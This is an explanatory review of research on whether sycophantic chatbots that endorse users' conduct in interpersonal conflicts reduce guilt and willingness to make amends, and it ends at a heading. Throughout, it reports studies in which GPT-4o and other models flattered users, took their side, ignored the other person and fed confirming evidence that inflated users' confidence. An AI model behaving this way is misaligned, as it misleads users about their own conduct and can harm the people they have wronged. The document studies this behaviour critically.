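A chatbot might also make people less willing to make amends just by making them feel better. Guilt is unpleasant, and one way to relieve it is to put right whatever caused it. The sister who left her brother off the party list has one less reason to ring him if a chatbot has already talked her out of her guilt.

*A Theory of Guilt Appeals*, a review of research on guilt and behavior, describes guilt as what people feel when they think they have broken one of their own moral norms and harmed someone. Guilt includes a sense of responsibility and can lead people to confess, apologize or avoid repeating the act. The review also lists excuses as an effect of guilt, so guilt does not always lead to amends.

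A chatbot can lower guilt by changing what the user believes or by soothing the feeling itself. If the sister is convinced by "You did nothing wrong," she no longer thinks she has anything to feel guilty about. "Don't be so hard on yourself" could make her feel better even though she still thinks she was unkind. GPT-4o's reply to the man who announced his wife's pregnancy at Christmas gave both kinds of reassurance. To learn whether easing guilt is enough to remove the motive to make amends, researchers would need to test replies that soothe users without clearing them of fault.

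A chatbot could also keep guilt from arising by never mentioning the harm. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 7,978 people. Participants treated others better when they were told the consequences of their choices than when they could avoid finding out, and the information made more difference to people prone to guilt. Their behavior barely changed when strangers could see it. The experiment tested generosity to strangers, not amends, but it suggests that many people will avoid learning about harm if they can. That is easy in a conversation that never touches on how the brother found out about the party.

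### Guilt and shame

Psychologists usually distinguish guilt, which is about an act ("I did something unkind"), from shame, which is about the self ("I'm an unkind person"). A woman who feels guilty about not inviting her brother to dinner can admit it, apologize and invite him next time. But another dinner won't change what kind of person she is, so if she feels ashamed she may prefer to avoid him, or to decide that he deserved it. On this view, easing her guilt gives her less reason to call him, but easing her shame makes it easier for her to call. An AI that tells her "You're not a terrible person, but I can see why he's hurt" might ease her shame without easing her guilt.

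People who feel guilty about something are often ashamed of it too, and shame can also lead to an apology. In a master's thesis, *The Effects of Post-Transgression Responses on Apology*, Guilfoyle (2014) grouped guilt, shame and embarrassment together as "social pain", the distress of feeling rejected or devalued by someone whose company you want. In an experiment with 197 undergraduates, offenders felt more social pain when the victim openly held a grudge or wanted revenge, and this made them more willing to apologize. If a sister who has wronged her brother is ashamed partly because she fears losing him, an AI that comforts her could ease that fear and make her less likely to apologize.

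### Meditation and amends

The most direct evidence that relief from guilt can make people less likely to make amends comes from research on meditation. *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (2021), by Andrew Hafenbrack, Matthew LaPalme and Isabelle Solal, reports eight experiments with more than 1,400 people. Participants included American adults recruited online, graduate students in Portugal, and a group made up mostly of business undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, according to the University of Washington's *Mindfulness meditation can reduce guilt, leading to unintended negative social consequences* (2022).

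In the first experiment, people wrote about either a time they had felt guilty or what they had done the day before. They then listened to an eight-minute recording, which was either a meditation focused on the sensations of breathing or instructions to let their minds wander. The people who meditated felt less guilty afterwards, whichever topic they had written about.

In two later experiments, participants wrote about a time they had wronged someone and felt guilty. Some then meditated, and afterward everyone divided an imaginary $100 among a birthday present for that person, a charity for flood victims and themselves. Those who had meditated gave the person they had wronged about 17% less than those who had not, and Hafenbrack writes that most of the difference went "into their own pockets".

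Lower guilt statistically accounted for the difference. In another experiment, meditation weakened the link between having wronged someone and wanting to make amends. Guilt again helped explain this, beyond what other emotions explained.

The breathing recording in these experiments contained no opinion on the offense, yet participants became less generous to the person they had wronged. A chatbot that soothed the sister without taking her side would have a similar effect.

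The evidence is limited, partly because the money was imaginary and a birthday present is an indirect way to make amends. The experiments averaged about 175 participants each. A two-group study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations, and would often miss smaller ones. All eight experiments also come from one team.

Another difficulty is that meditation changes more than guilt. *Meditating Away a Guilty Conscience*, the researchers' article in INSEAD Knowledge, says that focused breathing draws attention inward and "away from other people". Perhaps the meditators gave less because they were thinking less about the person they had wronged, and felt less guilty for the same reason. Measuring guilt and generosity in the same experiment cannot fully separate this explanation from the one in which they gave less because they felt less guilty.

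Cheng and colleagues rely on the self-focus explanation. They cite the meditation research as evidence that self-focused thinking makes people less likely to repair a relationship, and connect it to their finding that endorsing replies mentioned the other person less. This is a reasonable use of the research, but most of its tests concerned guilt. If the loss of guilt is the problem, any reply that comforts the sister carries some risk. If self-focus is the problem, a chatbot could comfort her safely as long as it also discussed her brother.

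The last of the eight experiments offers some support for the second possibility. It compared focused breathing with loving-kindness meditation, in which people picture others and wish them happiness. After writing about someone they had wronged, people who did the loving-kindness exercise were more willing to contact that person, apologize and make up. They felt more love and paid more attention to others, which explained the difference.

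Hafenbrack concludes that loving-kindness meditation relieves stress "without diminishing the desire to make amends". But the team compared it with focused breathing, which they believe lowers that desire, so the result doesn't show whether loving-kindness meditation increases the desire, leaves it unchanged or just lowers it less.

*Guilt is effectively induced by a written auto-biographical essay* found that physical pain did not relieve guilt, although some earlier experiments had suggested that it can. In the study, 102 men wrote about something they felt guilty about, which made them feel very guilty, and then underwent either painful heat or cold or a harmless imitation of it. If pain did relieve guilt, it would be another way for people to lose the motive to make amends without making any.

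### Self-forgiveness and letting oneself off

People who have done something wrong can feel better about themselves in different ways. The sister might accept that she was unkind, apologize and eventually stop reproaching herself. Or she might decide that the restaurant was too small and her brother too sensitive. A questionnaire that measures only how she feels about herself could give her the same score in both cases.

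*No genuine self-forgiveness without accepting responsibility* (Wenzel, Woodyatt and Hedrick, 2012) calls the second outcome pseudo self-forgiveness. Normally, the more responsible people feel for an offense, the worse they feel about themselves. In genuine self-forgiveness this link weakens, so people can hold themselves fully responsible and still respect themselves.

In a role-play with 90 people, Wenzel and colleagues found that those who accepted more responsibility forgave themselves much less, but this was less true of people who confessed to the victim. Confessing seemed to help by letting them recommit to the values they had violated. A second study followed 74 people who had really wronged someone. Accepting responsibility was linked to lower self-esteem among those who did little to reaffirm those values, but not among those who did more. Both samples are small, and the second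 study did not randomly assign people to reaffirm their values.

*The needs-based model of reconciliation* (Shnabel, Ullrich and Nadler, 2022) describes a 2014 experiment by Lydia Woodyatt and Michael Wenzel with people who had wronged someone a few days earlier. Some wrote about why the value they had violated mattered to them and about a time when they had lived up to it. Others wrote about an important but unrelated value, or did no such exercise. People who wrote about the violated value worked through their shame. They forgave themselves more genuinely, which made them readier to reconcile with the victim a week later.

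The other exercises had offenders write about unrelated values, practice compassion for themselves, or remember times when others had loved and accepted them. According to *Working Through Psychological Needs Following Transgressions to Arrive at Self-Forgiveness*, a handbook chapter that covers this and related research, offenders felt better afterward but did not take more responsibility or do more to make amends, and over time they trusted themselves less.

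Woodyatt and Wenzel's result conflicts with Schumann's finding that people apologize better after writing about an unrelated value. Schumann scored what people said they would say to the victim, while Woodyatt and Wenzel looked at responsibility and reconciliation. Even so, their result is another reason to doubt that feeling secure is enough for people to make amends.

It also seems to conflict with the older finding that praising people's compassion makes them defend an uncompassionate act. The source of the affirmation may explain the difference. A woman who is told "You're a caring sister" can treat the caring she is already credited with as evidence that leaving her brother out was not so bad. That argument is harder to sustain if she writes about why it matters to include family. No study described here tested this explanation by comparing the two directly.

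Praise from others does not always relieve people's guilt. In an experiment with 113 people who believed they had let down a partner, men who had received flattering feedback about their personality forgave themselves less than other men, apparently because they took more responsibility. Women showed no such effect, and an effect that appears in only one sex could easily be due to chance. Still, the result for men is the opposite of what one would expect if compliments simply relieved guilt.

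Sometimes people need relief from guilt. *What makes self-forgiveness so difficult (for some)?* (Woodyatt, de Vel-Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 80 Americans, 41 of whom described something they could not forgive themselves for. One woman still blamed herself for the bullying her daughter had suffered at school, although she had moved the girl four years earlier. A man still felt awful about something that he and the other people involved had got past about 20 years before. Guilt like this no longer leads to useful amends, so a chatbot that eased it would do little harm. The 39 people who had forgiven themselves often still felt regret, but it no longer dominated their lives.

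### Acceptance from the victim

The needs-based model of reconciliation predicts almost the reverse of the guilt account. Nurit Shnabel and Arie Nadler proposed in 2008 that a conflict leaves victims feeling powerless and offenders feeling immoral and afraid of exclusion. Offenders therefore need acceptance, and without it they may protect their moral image by playing down the harm or blaming the victim. Acceptance should make them readier to reconcile, so if the model is right, making offenders feel better about themselves could help.

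In one of Shnabel and Nadler's experiments, 94 Israeli students imagined that one employee had taken over another's job while the other was on a short leave. Some imagined losing the job, and others imagined gaining it. The other employee then praised either their professional skills, which was meant to make them feel capable, or their interpersonal skills, which was meant to make them feel accepted. Those who had gained the job were more willing to reconcile after praise for their interpersonal skills, while those who had lost it tended to be more willing after praise for their professional skills.

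Attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results:

| Study | Participants | Story | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shnabel and Nadler, 2008 | 94 Israeli students | A colleague takes over the job of someone on maternity leave or military duty | Predicted pattern |
| Gilbert, 2016 | 144 American students | The same, but the leave is for a honeymoon | No predicted pattern |
| Baranski and colleagues, 2020, older materials | Students at eight universities | The honeymoon story | No predicted pattern |
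| Baranski and colleagues, 2020, new materials | Students at eight universities | A student replaces a roommate who is away visiting family | Predicted pattern for offenders, but victims also responded more to acceptance |

Baranski, Baskin and colleagues (2020) tested 2,738 participants in *Many Labs 5*, far more than the earlier studies. They wrote the roommate story because undergraduates could relate to it more easily than to one set in an office. The new story may well have been a better test, but the victims' responses suggest a simpler explanation than the model's. Perhaps being liked makes most people friendlier, whichever side of a conflict they are on. FORRT's replication database lists one replication of *A needs-based model of reconciliation* as failed and the other as mixed.

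Willingness to reconcile also differs from willingness to apologize. Shnabel and colleagues define it as believing the relationship can improve and being ready to put effort into improving it. The sister could want that very much and still hope nobody mentions the party again. In the original experiment, offenders were more willing to reconcile than victims even before receiving any message. Shnabel and colleagues attribute this to offenders finding it easier to move on.

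One experiment from this research fits the guilt account better. Eighty-six students divided extra course credit between themselves and another player. Those who then learned that only they had been unfair later gave more to the other player than those who learned that both had been fair. Students who learned that both had been unfair did not give more, and they were more vengeful. If a chatbot persuades the sister that her brother wronged her too by making a scene, she may feel less need to make it up to him, even if she still accepts that she was unkind.

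Acceptance from the victim can also reduce apologies, depending on how the victim expresses it. In Guilfoyle's experiment, offenders were less willing to apologize when the victim forgave them outright ("I forgive you for being late") than when the victim implied forgiveness ("no worries, it's no big deal"). The implied version caused more social pain, perhaps because it left offenders unsure whether they had been forgiven. Guilfoyle also describes earlier research in which forgiveness made offenders more willing to apologize than a grudge or silence did. These findings are hard to explain with one theory, but they suggest that some remaining discomfort can help prompt an apology.

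### Acceptance from a chatbot

A chatbot cannot give the sister her brother's forgiveness. The best evidence on whether someone else's acceptance can take its place comes from *Beyond need satisfaction* (2014), by Shnabel, Nadler and John Dovidio. In their first experiment, 173 Israeli students read about three flatmates with a burst pipe. One overslept and failed to let the plumber in, so another had to come back and was late for an important exam. The third was abroad. Some students imagined being the one who overslept, and received a message from either the flatmate they had let down or the one abroad, telling them that they were a good person and that the sender liked them. A control group received no message.

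Both messages made the offenders feel more moral, but only the message from the flatmate they had let down increased their trust in that flatmate and made them significantly more willing to reconcile than the control group.

The second experiment, with 305 students, was about colleagues at work, and its results were even less encouraging. A kind message from an outsider made offenders think the outsider saw them more favorably, but it did not improve how they thought the victim saw them. Statistically, this made them less inclined to reconcile, a finding that the 2022 review leaves out. In both experiments, the offense was imaginary and the outsider knew both the offender and the victim.

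Some outsiders seem better than others at encouraging reconciliation. In a study of national conflict, 177 Israeli Jews read about a massacre in which their side had been either victims or perpetrators. A suitable message from a Palestinian or Jordanian official made them readier to reconcile with Palestinians, but one from a United Nations official did not. Participants saw the Jordanian as more representative of the Palestinians than the UN official, and this explained the difference. By analogy, the sister might be readier to reconcile after hearing "we still love you" from her brother's wife than after a similar message from a neutral acquaintance.

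A chatbot has even less connection to the brother than the flatmate abroad had to the person who was late for the exam. It doesn't know him and can't speak for him. If offenders fear exclusion, as in the needs-based model, acceptance from something that belongs to no family or group of friends should do little to reassure them. But some people may use a chatbot more like a diary than an outside adviser. They might take its reassurance as their own conclusion, in which case research on messages from other people would be a poor guide to its effects.

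The needs-based model's prediction also depends on what the chatbot approves of. The flatmates' message praised the offender's character and did not defend oversleeping. If a chatbot convinces the sister that she did nothing wrong, she no longer sees herself as an offender, so she has no damaged moral image to restore and no need for her brother's acceptance. The model gives some reason to think that "you're a good person" could help, but little to think that "you did nothing wrong" would.

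### Guilt in the chatbot experiments

Cheng and colleagues report no measure of guilt in their *Science* paper, so their results can't show whether guilt connects a chatbot's reply to people's willingness to make amends. The results do suggest that the endorsing chatbots did more than soothe people, because soothing alone would not have made participants feel so much more in the right, and neither would moral credits. Guilt may still play a part, because people who become convinced they were right should also feel less guilty.

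Participants in Study 3 may have felt some guilt before the chat began, because they first wrote an account of their conflict. Writing about a past wrong can bring guilt back strongly, as it did in the experiment with painful heat and cold. But participants in that experiment described something they felt guilty about, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked for conflicts in which either side might be right. Some participants in Study 3 probably felt more annoyed than guilty. The critical chatbot could then have created new guilt, rather than the endorsing chatbot relieving existing guilt.

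To find out, researchers could add ratings of guilt and shame to the experiment on praise outlined earlier, along with a chatbot that comforts users without commenting on their conduct. If this chatbot lowered guilt and willingness to make amends but did not change how right users thought they were, that would be good evidence that guilt itself affects willingness to make amends. Researchers would need to measure shame separately because comfort could ease both feelings. The sister might feel less need to apologize but also less afraid to face her brother, and averaging these effects could make it look as if the chatbot had done nothing.

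## Who is to blame

The sister can feel guilty about leaving her brother off the party list only if she thinks she was responsible for hurting him. In psychology, an attribution is a person's explanation of what caused an event and who is responsible for it. A chatbot can change the sister's attributions without making her blame her brother more. In an experiment with 1,099 people, an affirming chatbot did not make users blame the other person more than a neutral one did.

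### Cause, control, intention and justification

In an influential theory, the psychologist Bernard Weiner describes responsibility as the outcome of several judgments. People consider whether a person or the circumstances caused the harm, and whether that person could have acted differently. Someone who faints and knocks over a lamp caused the damage but could not have prevented it, so hardly anyone would hold him responsible. Even when someone could have prevented the harm, people blame him less if he didn't mean to cause it or had a good enough reason, such as pulling a child away from a fire.

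Weiner argues that these judgments affect feelings, which then affect behavior. People get angry with someone they hold responsible for harm, and feel guilty when they hold themselves responsible. A 2004 meta-analysis by Udo Rudolph and colleagues, covering 64 studies and more than 12,000 people, supported this sequence for helping and aggression. But those studies were mainly about how people react to others, so they are only indirect evidence about how offenders judge themselves and respond.

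*BayesBench* (2026), a test of how language models update their beliefs, uses the distinction between excuses and justifications that the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman drew in 1968. People who make an excuse admit that the act may look bad but deny full responsibility, as in "I was exhausted and not thinking clearly." People who offer a justification accept responsibility but deny that the act was wrong, as in "She had it coming after what she said."

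If the sister believes the restaurant couldn't take a bigger group, she can still be sorry about the result and offer her brother dinner. If she believes he deserved to be left out because he ruined three earlier parties, she has little reason to do either. Cheng and colleagues' question about rightness detects justifications better than excuses, because someone who snapped at a friend out of exhaustion may rate her conduct as wrong and still feel barely responsible for it. A chatbot that supplied only excuses might therefore make people less willing to make amends without much changing how right they feel.

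The pregnancy announcement story shows how replies can change each judgment. The expectant father had planned to tell only his parents. When his siblings became suspicious, he told them too and asked them to keep the news secret, but his brother told the sister-in-law who had miscarried. The table compares the two plain replies that Cheng and colleagues showed to participants.

| Judgment | Critical reply | Endorsing reply |
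| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | He shared the news in his sister-in-law's home soon after her miscarriage. | Emotions are unpredictable, and it is normal for her to be upset in her circumstances. |
| Control | He could have waited and told his parents in private. | He was as cautious as he could be in the situation. |
| Intention | He was inconsiderate and did not think it through. | He tried to be considerate of her loss. |
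| Justification | None. Six weeks is early to announce a pregnancy, and the decision was also his wife's. | Wanting to share happy news with family is natural. |

A chatbot can acknowledge that someone meant well and still hold them responsible. In the friendly version of the critical reply, for example, the AI told the father that he probably hadn't meant to upset anyone but was still in the wrong.

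The endorsing reply cleared the father without blaming anyone else. None of the replies mentioned that the brother had passed on a secret, which would have been the easiest way to shift the blame.

In other replies, the AI comes closer to accusing someone. In another case that Cheng and colleagues collected, a new mother had put up a "do not knock" sign for packages. She was annoyed when a food deliverer saw the sign and silently left her meal at the door. A human commenter pointed out that the deliverer had followed her instructions. GPT-4o replied that she had taken "reasonable steps to communicate" what she wanted, which implies that the deliverer was at fault.

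### Victims and offenders tell different stories

In 1990, Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Sara Wotman asked people to write about a time someone had made them angry and a time they had made someone else angry. As victims, people tended to describe the other person's behavior as arbitrary or impossible to understand, and the harm as lasting. The same people usually gave understandable reasons for their own offenses and treated those incidents as over.

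The researchers suggested that victims often put up with several provocations before they react. The offender notices only the last one, so the reaction seems excessive. The brother might say that his sister has been leaving him out of things for years, while she might say that he made a scene about one small party.

Each person described two different incidents, so the contrast could partly reflect which incidents people chose. When writing about their own offenses, they may prefer ones they had good reasons for. Stillwell and Baumeister avoided this problem in 1997 by giving everyone the same story and asking them to retell it from the victim's or the offender's side. Both groups distorted the facts to about the same extent, so a chatbot that always took the absent person's side would be no more accurate than one that always took the user's.

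A chatbot usually gets only one side of a dispute. In Study 3, Cheng and colleagues asked participants, "What was your side of the story?" The Reddit posts in their other experiments came with the writers' own explanations, and GPT-4o had to do little more than repeat these to endorse the writers' conduct. The expectant father wrote that "circumstances changed" once his siblings suspected something. The woman who bought the Cartier ring said that she hadn't thought about the cost, and the mother whose daughter refused to cook described how her sister had lost her temper with the girl.

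Who tells the story affects models' verdicts, though not always in the narrator's favor. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed their verdicts when the researchers retold the same conflict from a different narrative perspective. In one case, the researchers tried to invite agreement by replacing the narrator's closing question about being at fault with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. In some conflicts, a user who sounds unsure may get a kinder verdict than one who sounds certain.

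Verdicts against the absent person were much more stable than verdicts that nobody was at fault. In one comparison, only 9% of verdicts against the absent person changed when the researchers altered the story or the way they asked about it, compared with 54% of no-fault verdicts. If a chatbot has concluded from the sister's account that her brother behaved badly, she probably won't change its answer by telling the story a little differently.

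*What Did They Mean?* (2026) looked at how versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini handle ambiguous social situations. In teacher-student conflicts, four of nine replies aligned with the narrator when the story was in the first person, and none of nine did when it was in the third person. That was the largest of several differences the researchers examined, and with so few replies it could easily be chance (p is about 0.08).

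A more consistent problem in the same study was false caution. In 63 of 72 replies, the models used words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but still based the whole answer on one interpretation. Telling the sister that her brother is "possibly" jealous does little to help her if the chatbot then gives her advice that assumes he is.

A chatbot could instead ask the sister to imagine how the party looked to her brother. This might make her more sympathetic, but it may not help her understand him. According to *ASIDE* (2026), a paper on conflict between partners, 25 experiments showed that people judged someone's thoughts and feelings more accurately after getting that person's perspective directly, but not after being told to imagine it. To find out why her brother was so hurt, the sister would have to ask him. The chatbot can only guess too, whether it criticizes her or approves of what she did.

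### How self-serving people's explanations are

Strong evidence supports the claim that users bring a chatbot an account that already favors them. In a 2004 meta-analysis of 266 studies, Amy Mezulis and colleagues found that people attribute good events to themselves, and to lasting and general causes, much more than they do bad events (d = 0.96). This self-serving bias appeared in nearly every group, but it was much larger in samples from the United States (1.05) than in Asian samples (0.30) or among people with depression (0.21). A depressed user may blame herself too readily, in which case a chatbot that tells her she did nothing wrong could be correcting an error.

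Much of this research is about success and failure, such as on a test, and offenses against other people may be different. Closeness also seems to reduce the bias. In 1998, Constantine Sedikides and colleagues had pairs of people work on a task together. Members of distant pairs took more personal responsibility for the pair's success than for its failure, but members of close pairs did not. The sister may describe a quarrel with her brother more fairly than one with a stranger, although people who are angry with each other may not behave like a close pair.

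In 1971, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed a related claim, which has weaker support, that people explain their own behavior by the situation and other people's behavior by character. If so, the sister would say that she left her brother out because the table was small, and that he complained because he is oversensitive. A chatbot given only her account would receive a description of her circumstances and his personality.

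Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies found almost no overall tendency for people to explain their own behavior by the situation and other people's by their character, with average effects between −0.02 and 0.10. The tendency did appear for negative events and when the two people knew each other well, but it reversed for positive events. This pattern looks more like self-serving bias than a general tendency. A quarrel between a sister and brother is a negative event between people who know each other well, so the sister may well excuse herself and criticize her brother's character, but the best explanation is that she wants to look good.

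Malle, Joshua Knobe and Sarah Nelson later found instead that people explained their own actions more often by their reasons, meaning what they had wanted or believed, and other people's more often by background causes such as personality or upbringing. This fits the stories Baumeister and colleagues collected, in which people's own hurtful behavior made sense to them but the behavior of those who had hurt them did not. The sister might therefore tell a chatbot a lot about what she was trying to do and very little about what her brother was thinking.

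### What the replies leave out

To see what the chatbot adds to what users tell it, Cheng and colleagues analyzed its messages in Study 3. They had GPT-4o label whether each message mentioned anyone besides the user and whether it considered why that person might see things differently. Two experts checked 100 messages for each label. They agreed with each other about 85% of the time, and with GPT-4o at least as often.

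The endorsing chatbot considered the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages. The critical chatbot did this much more often throughout the conversation, and it mentioned other people more often except in the opening and closing messages. The technology news site The Decoder describes two chats that Cheng and colleagues published about a user's decision not to invite a sibling. The endorsing chatbot approved of the decision and praised how the user had communicated it. The critical chatbot called the decision unjustified and pressed the user to consider the sibling's view.

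A critical chatbot can hardly avoid mentioning the person it says the user has wronged, so a neutral chatbot is a fairer comparison for an affirming one. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the affirming chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less prosocial than the advice from both the neutral and the challenging chatbots. Affirming replies therefore seem to neglect other people even when compared with replies from a chatbot that takes no side.

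However, neglecting the brother is different from blaming him. Cheng and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o for labeling messages give "Sarah was being unreasonable" as an example of a message that mentions another person, so a chatbot that attacked the brother in every message would have scored very high. The endorsing chatbot's lower score suggests that it mostly discussed the user rather than the other person's faults.

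The analysis also does not show what users were thinking. Someone can read eight messages about herself and still picture her brother looking at the photographs. According to Stanford's summary of the research, users became "less empathetic", but the main text of the *Science* paper reports no measure of empathy.

### Whether approval shifts blame

Ibrahim and colleagues found in their longer study that people with an affirming chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives. One possible reason was that the chatbot had left them with a worse opinion of the people they had quarreled with. To test this, they compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one in a preregistered experiment on conflict scenarios, and asked the 1,099 participants directly about blame and perspective-taking. After a single conversation, affirmation had neither increased blame of the other person nor reduced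 perspective-taking.

This result appears in a footnote, without effect sizes, confidence intervals, or any result for repair intention. Judging roughly from the sample size, if half the participants talked to each chatbot, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. If the two groups' averages were identical, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.12 to 0.12 standard deviations. The study is therefore good evidence against a large or moderate shift in blame, but it could have missed a small one.

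The smallest effect that matters depends on the comparison. If approval accounted for half of the difference in rightness in Study 3, its effect would be about 0.3, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect on blame that large. Half of the difference in repair intention would be only about 0.13, and the experiment had little better than an even chance of detecting an effect that small.

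This result seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that affirming chatbots make users less willing to make amends by focusing their attention on themselves. The studies' different comparison groups could explain the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with criticism, and the criticism may have made people think harder about the person they had hurt. If criticism caused the whole difference, affirming and neutral chatbots should produce similar answers, as they did in the newer study. Answers would also be similar if people took the neutral chatbot's silence about fault as approval.

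The affirming chatbots also differed. Cheng and colleagues instructed theirs to treat the user's actions as morally acceptable, while Ibrahim and colleagues designed theirs to agree with the user's views and reasoning, which doesn't necessarily involve judging what the user did. Telling the sister "It makes sense that you wanted a quiet evening" may do less to change her view of who was at fault than telling her "You did nothing wrong." If this difference explains the results, approving of someone's actions could still shift blame even if agreeing with their views does not.

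But the two results may not conflict, because the teams measured different things. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they had been, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked how much they blamed the other person. Someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more. The sister, for example, could decide that she was entitled to a small party and that her brother was understandably hurt to miss it.

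The materials from Cheng and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. The researchers told the endorsing chatbot that the user was not in the wrong and had made choices that "made sense in context", but did not tell it to find fault with anyone else. The endorsing reply to the expectant father called his sister-in-law's distress normal. In the tests described earlier, models judged each side's account of a Reddit conflict separately. They cleared both parties nearly half the time, so this kind of answer is common outside the experiments too.

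This is the simplest way to reconcile the two results because it doesn't require either to be wrong. Other explanations are possible, and criticism may also have contributed to the gap in Study 3. Neither team has published results for both rightness and blame from the same participants, so nobody has yet shown that a chatbot can raise one without changing the other.

A chatbot that speaks kindly of the other person in a conflict may still make an apology less likely. For example, a woman who left her brother out of a party could end the conversation fond of him, sorry that he was upset and sure that she has nothing to apologize for. She might invite him to dinner without mentioning the party. He would probably prefer that to silence, but he would still be waiting for her to say that she was wrong to leave him out.

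Commercial chatbots may shift blame more than the ones in these experiments. Anthropic studied real conversations about relationships and found that Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. A single conversation with an affirming version of GPT-4o is also weak evidence of how a chatbot affects someone who complains about their brother every week and is told each time that he is being unfair.

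Future studies should ask about each person's responsibility separately. If participants had to divide 100% of the blame between themselves and the other person, anyone who came to blame themselves less would have to blame the other person more. A chatbot that persuaded a woman that neither she nor her brother was at fault could then seem to have made her blame him more.

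## Why the answer has influence

A chatbot knows less about a quarrel than the person describing it. The sister who left her brother off the party list remembers their history, while the chatbot has only the few paragraphs she typed. Even so, people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments thought they had been more in the right when the chatbot approved of what they had done than when it criticized them. They may have taken the reply as evidence from an impartial judge, or they may have felt understood, which may have made them readier to accept it.

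These explanations suggest different remedies. If people overestimate how impartial a chatbot is, warning them that it agrees with nearly everyone should weaken its influence. If the influence comes from feeling understood, a warning may do little, because people can feel understood by a friend they know to be biased.

### What approval is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Here the belief is "I was in the right" and the evidence is an adviser's approval:

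P(right | approval) = P(approval | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(approval | right) × P(right) + P(approval | wrong) × P(wrong)]

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the sister starts out 50% sure that she was right, and believes that the chatbot says "you were right" 90% of the time when this is true and 30% of the time when it is false. The rule gives (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75, so the chatbot's approval should make her 75% sure. If she believes instead that it says "you were right" 90% of the time either way, the result stays at 0.5, because the chatbot would probably have said the same thing if she had been wrong.

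The rule also applies to criticism. The sister again starts with a probability of 0.5 that she was right, and the table shows what that probability should be after she hears each verdict.

| How often the adviser approves | After approval | After criticism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of people in the right, 30% of people in the wrong | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 95% of people in the right, 80% of people in the wrong | 0.54 | 0.20 |
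| 90% of both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The adviser in the middle row usually flatters but has a little judgment. Its approval should barely affect the sister, but its criticism should affect her a great deal, just as a bad review means more from a critic who likes almost everything. If participants in Study 3 expected a chatbot like this, criticism would account for most of the gap between the two groups. Cheng and colleagues did not report asking what participants expected. It would have helped to ask them how many of 100 people who had behaved badly would be told by this chatbot that they were right.

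Real chatbots probably fall between the first two rows. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested told about half of the Reddit writers whom readers had blamed that they were not at fault. If the models also say this to 90% of people who were in the right, a figure chosen only for illustration, their approval should raise the sister's confidence that she was in the right from 0.5 to about 0.64.

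Repetition can make approval seem more informative than it is. With the adviser in the top row, each independent "you were right" triples the odds, so three of them would take the sister from even odds to 27 to 1, or 96% sure. But the second and third replies in a conversation come from the same model and rest on the same one-sided account, so they add almost nothing to the first. Someone who counts all three as independent will be far too confident.

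### Agreement that adds no information

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out what happens to people who take a chatbot's agreeable replies as fresh evidence. In their model, a person sees some initial evidence d₀, settles on a hypothesis h* and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and supplies new evidence drawn from the world as it is. After n pieces of evidence, the person's belief in any hypothesis h is proportional to

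p(h | d₀) × p(d₁ | h) × … × p(dₙ | h)

As evidence builds up, the hypothesis that best predicts it becomes the most probable. A sycophantic chatbot draws its evidence from p(d | h*), so it offers the examples one would expect to see if the user's hypothesis, h*, were true. A user who doesn't realize this and treats the examples as unbiased evidence becomes steadily surer of h*, whether or not it is true.

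Across many users, the average belief stays the same. If the initial evidence leads 60 people in 100 to one hypothesis and 40 to another, the split after chatting will still be about 60 to 40, but both groups will be more confident. This can happen even if nobody is vain or prone to wishful thinking, because they reason correctly from a false assumption about where the evidence came from.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12 and a disconfirming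 one 2-8-14.

| Chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirmed the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions about which sequences to give | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 affected people about as much as the chatbot designed to confirm their guesses. The results are clearer for confidence than for finding the rule, where the difference between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Dropout may also have affected the comparisons, since 16% of people who saw random numbers gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those with the confirming chatbot.

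These participants rated their confidence at the start and the end, so each group's share of the gap between them can be measured, which Study 3 does not allow. The confirming and disconfirming groups' changes in confidence differed by about 30 points, and roughly two thirds of that came from the fall in the disconfirming group. If quarrels worked the same way, approval would account for about a third of the gap in Study 3. But quarrels may work differently, because nothing a chatbot says about the party could refute the sister's view as cleanly as a single counterexample can refute a guess about numbers.

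Every sequence the confirming chatbot gave obeyed the true rule, and it misled people only by selecting which ones to show. A chatbot could mislead the sister in the same way by accurately discussing the small table and the parties her brother had ruined but never mentioning how he found out.

Unlike the chatbot in this model, Cheng and colleagues' endorsing chatbot approved of everyone's conduct, even when people suspected they had been wrong. Its approval contradicted those people's suspicion, so the average rating could rise instead of staying the same. The model describes the sister better if she is already fairly sure she did nothing wrong when she opens the chat.

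### Whether people allow for flattery

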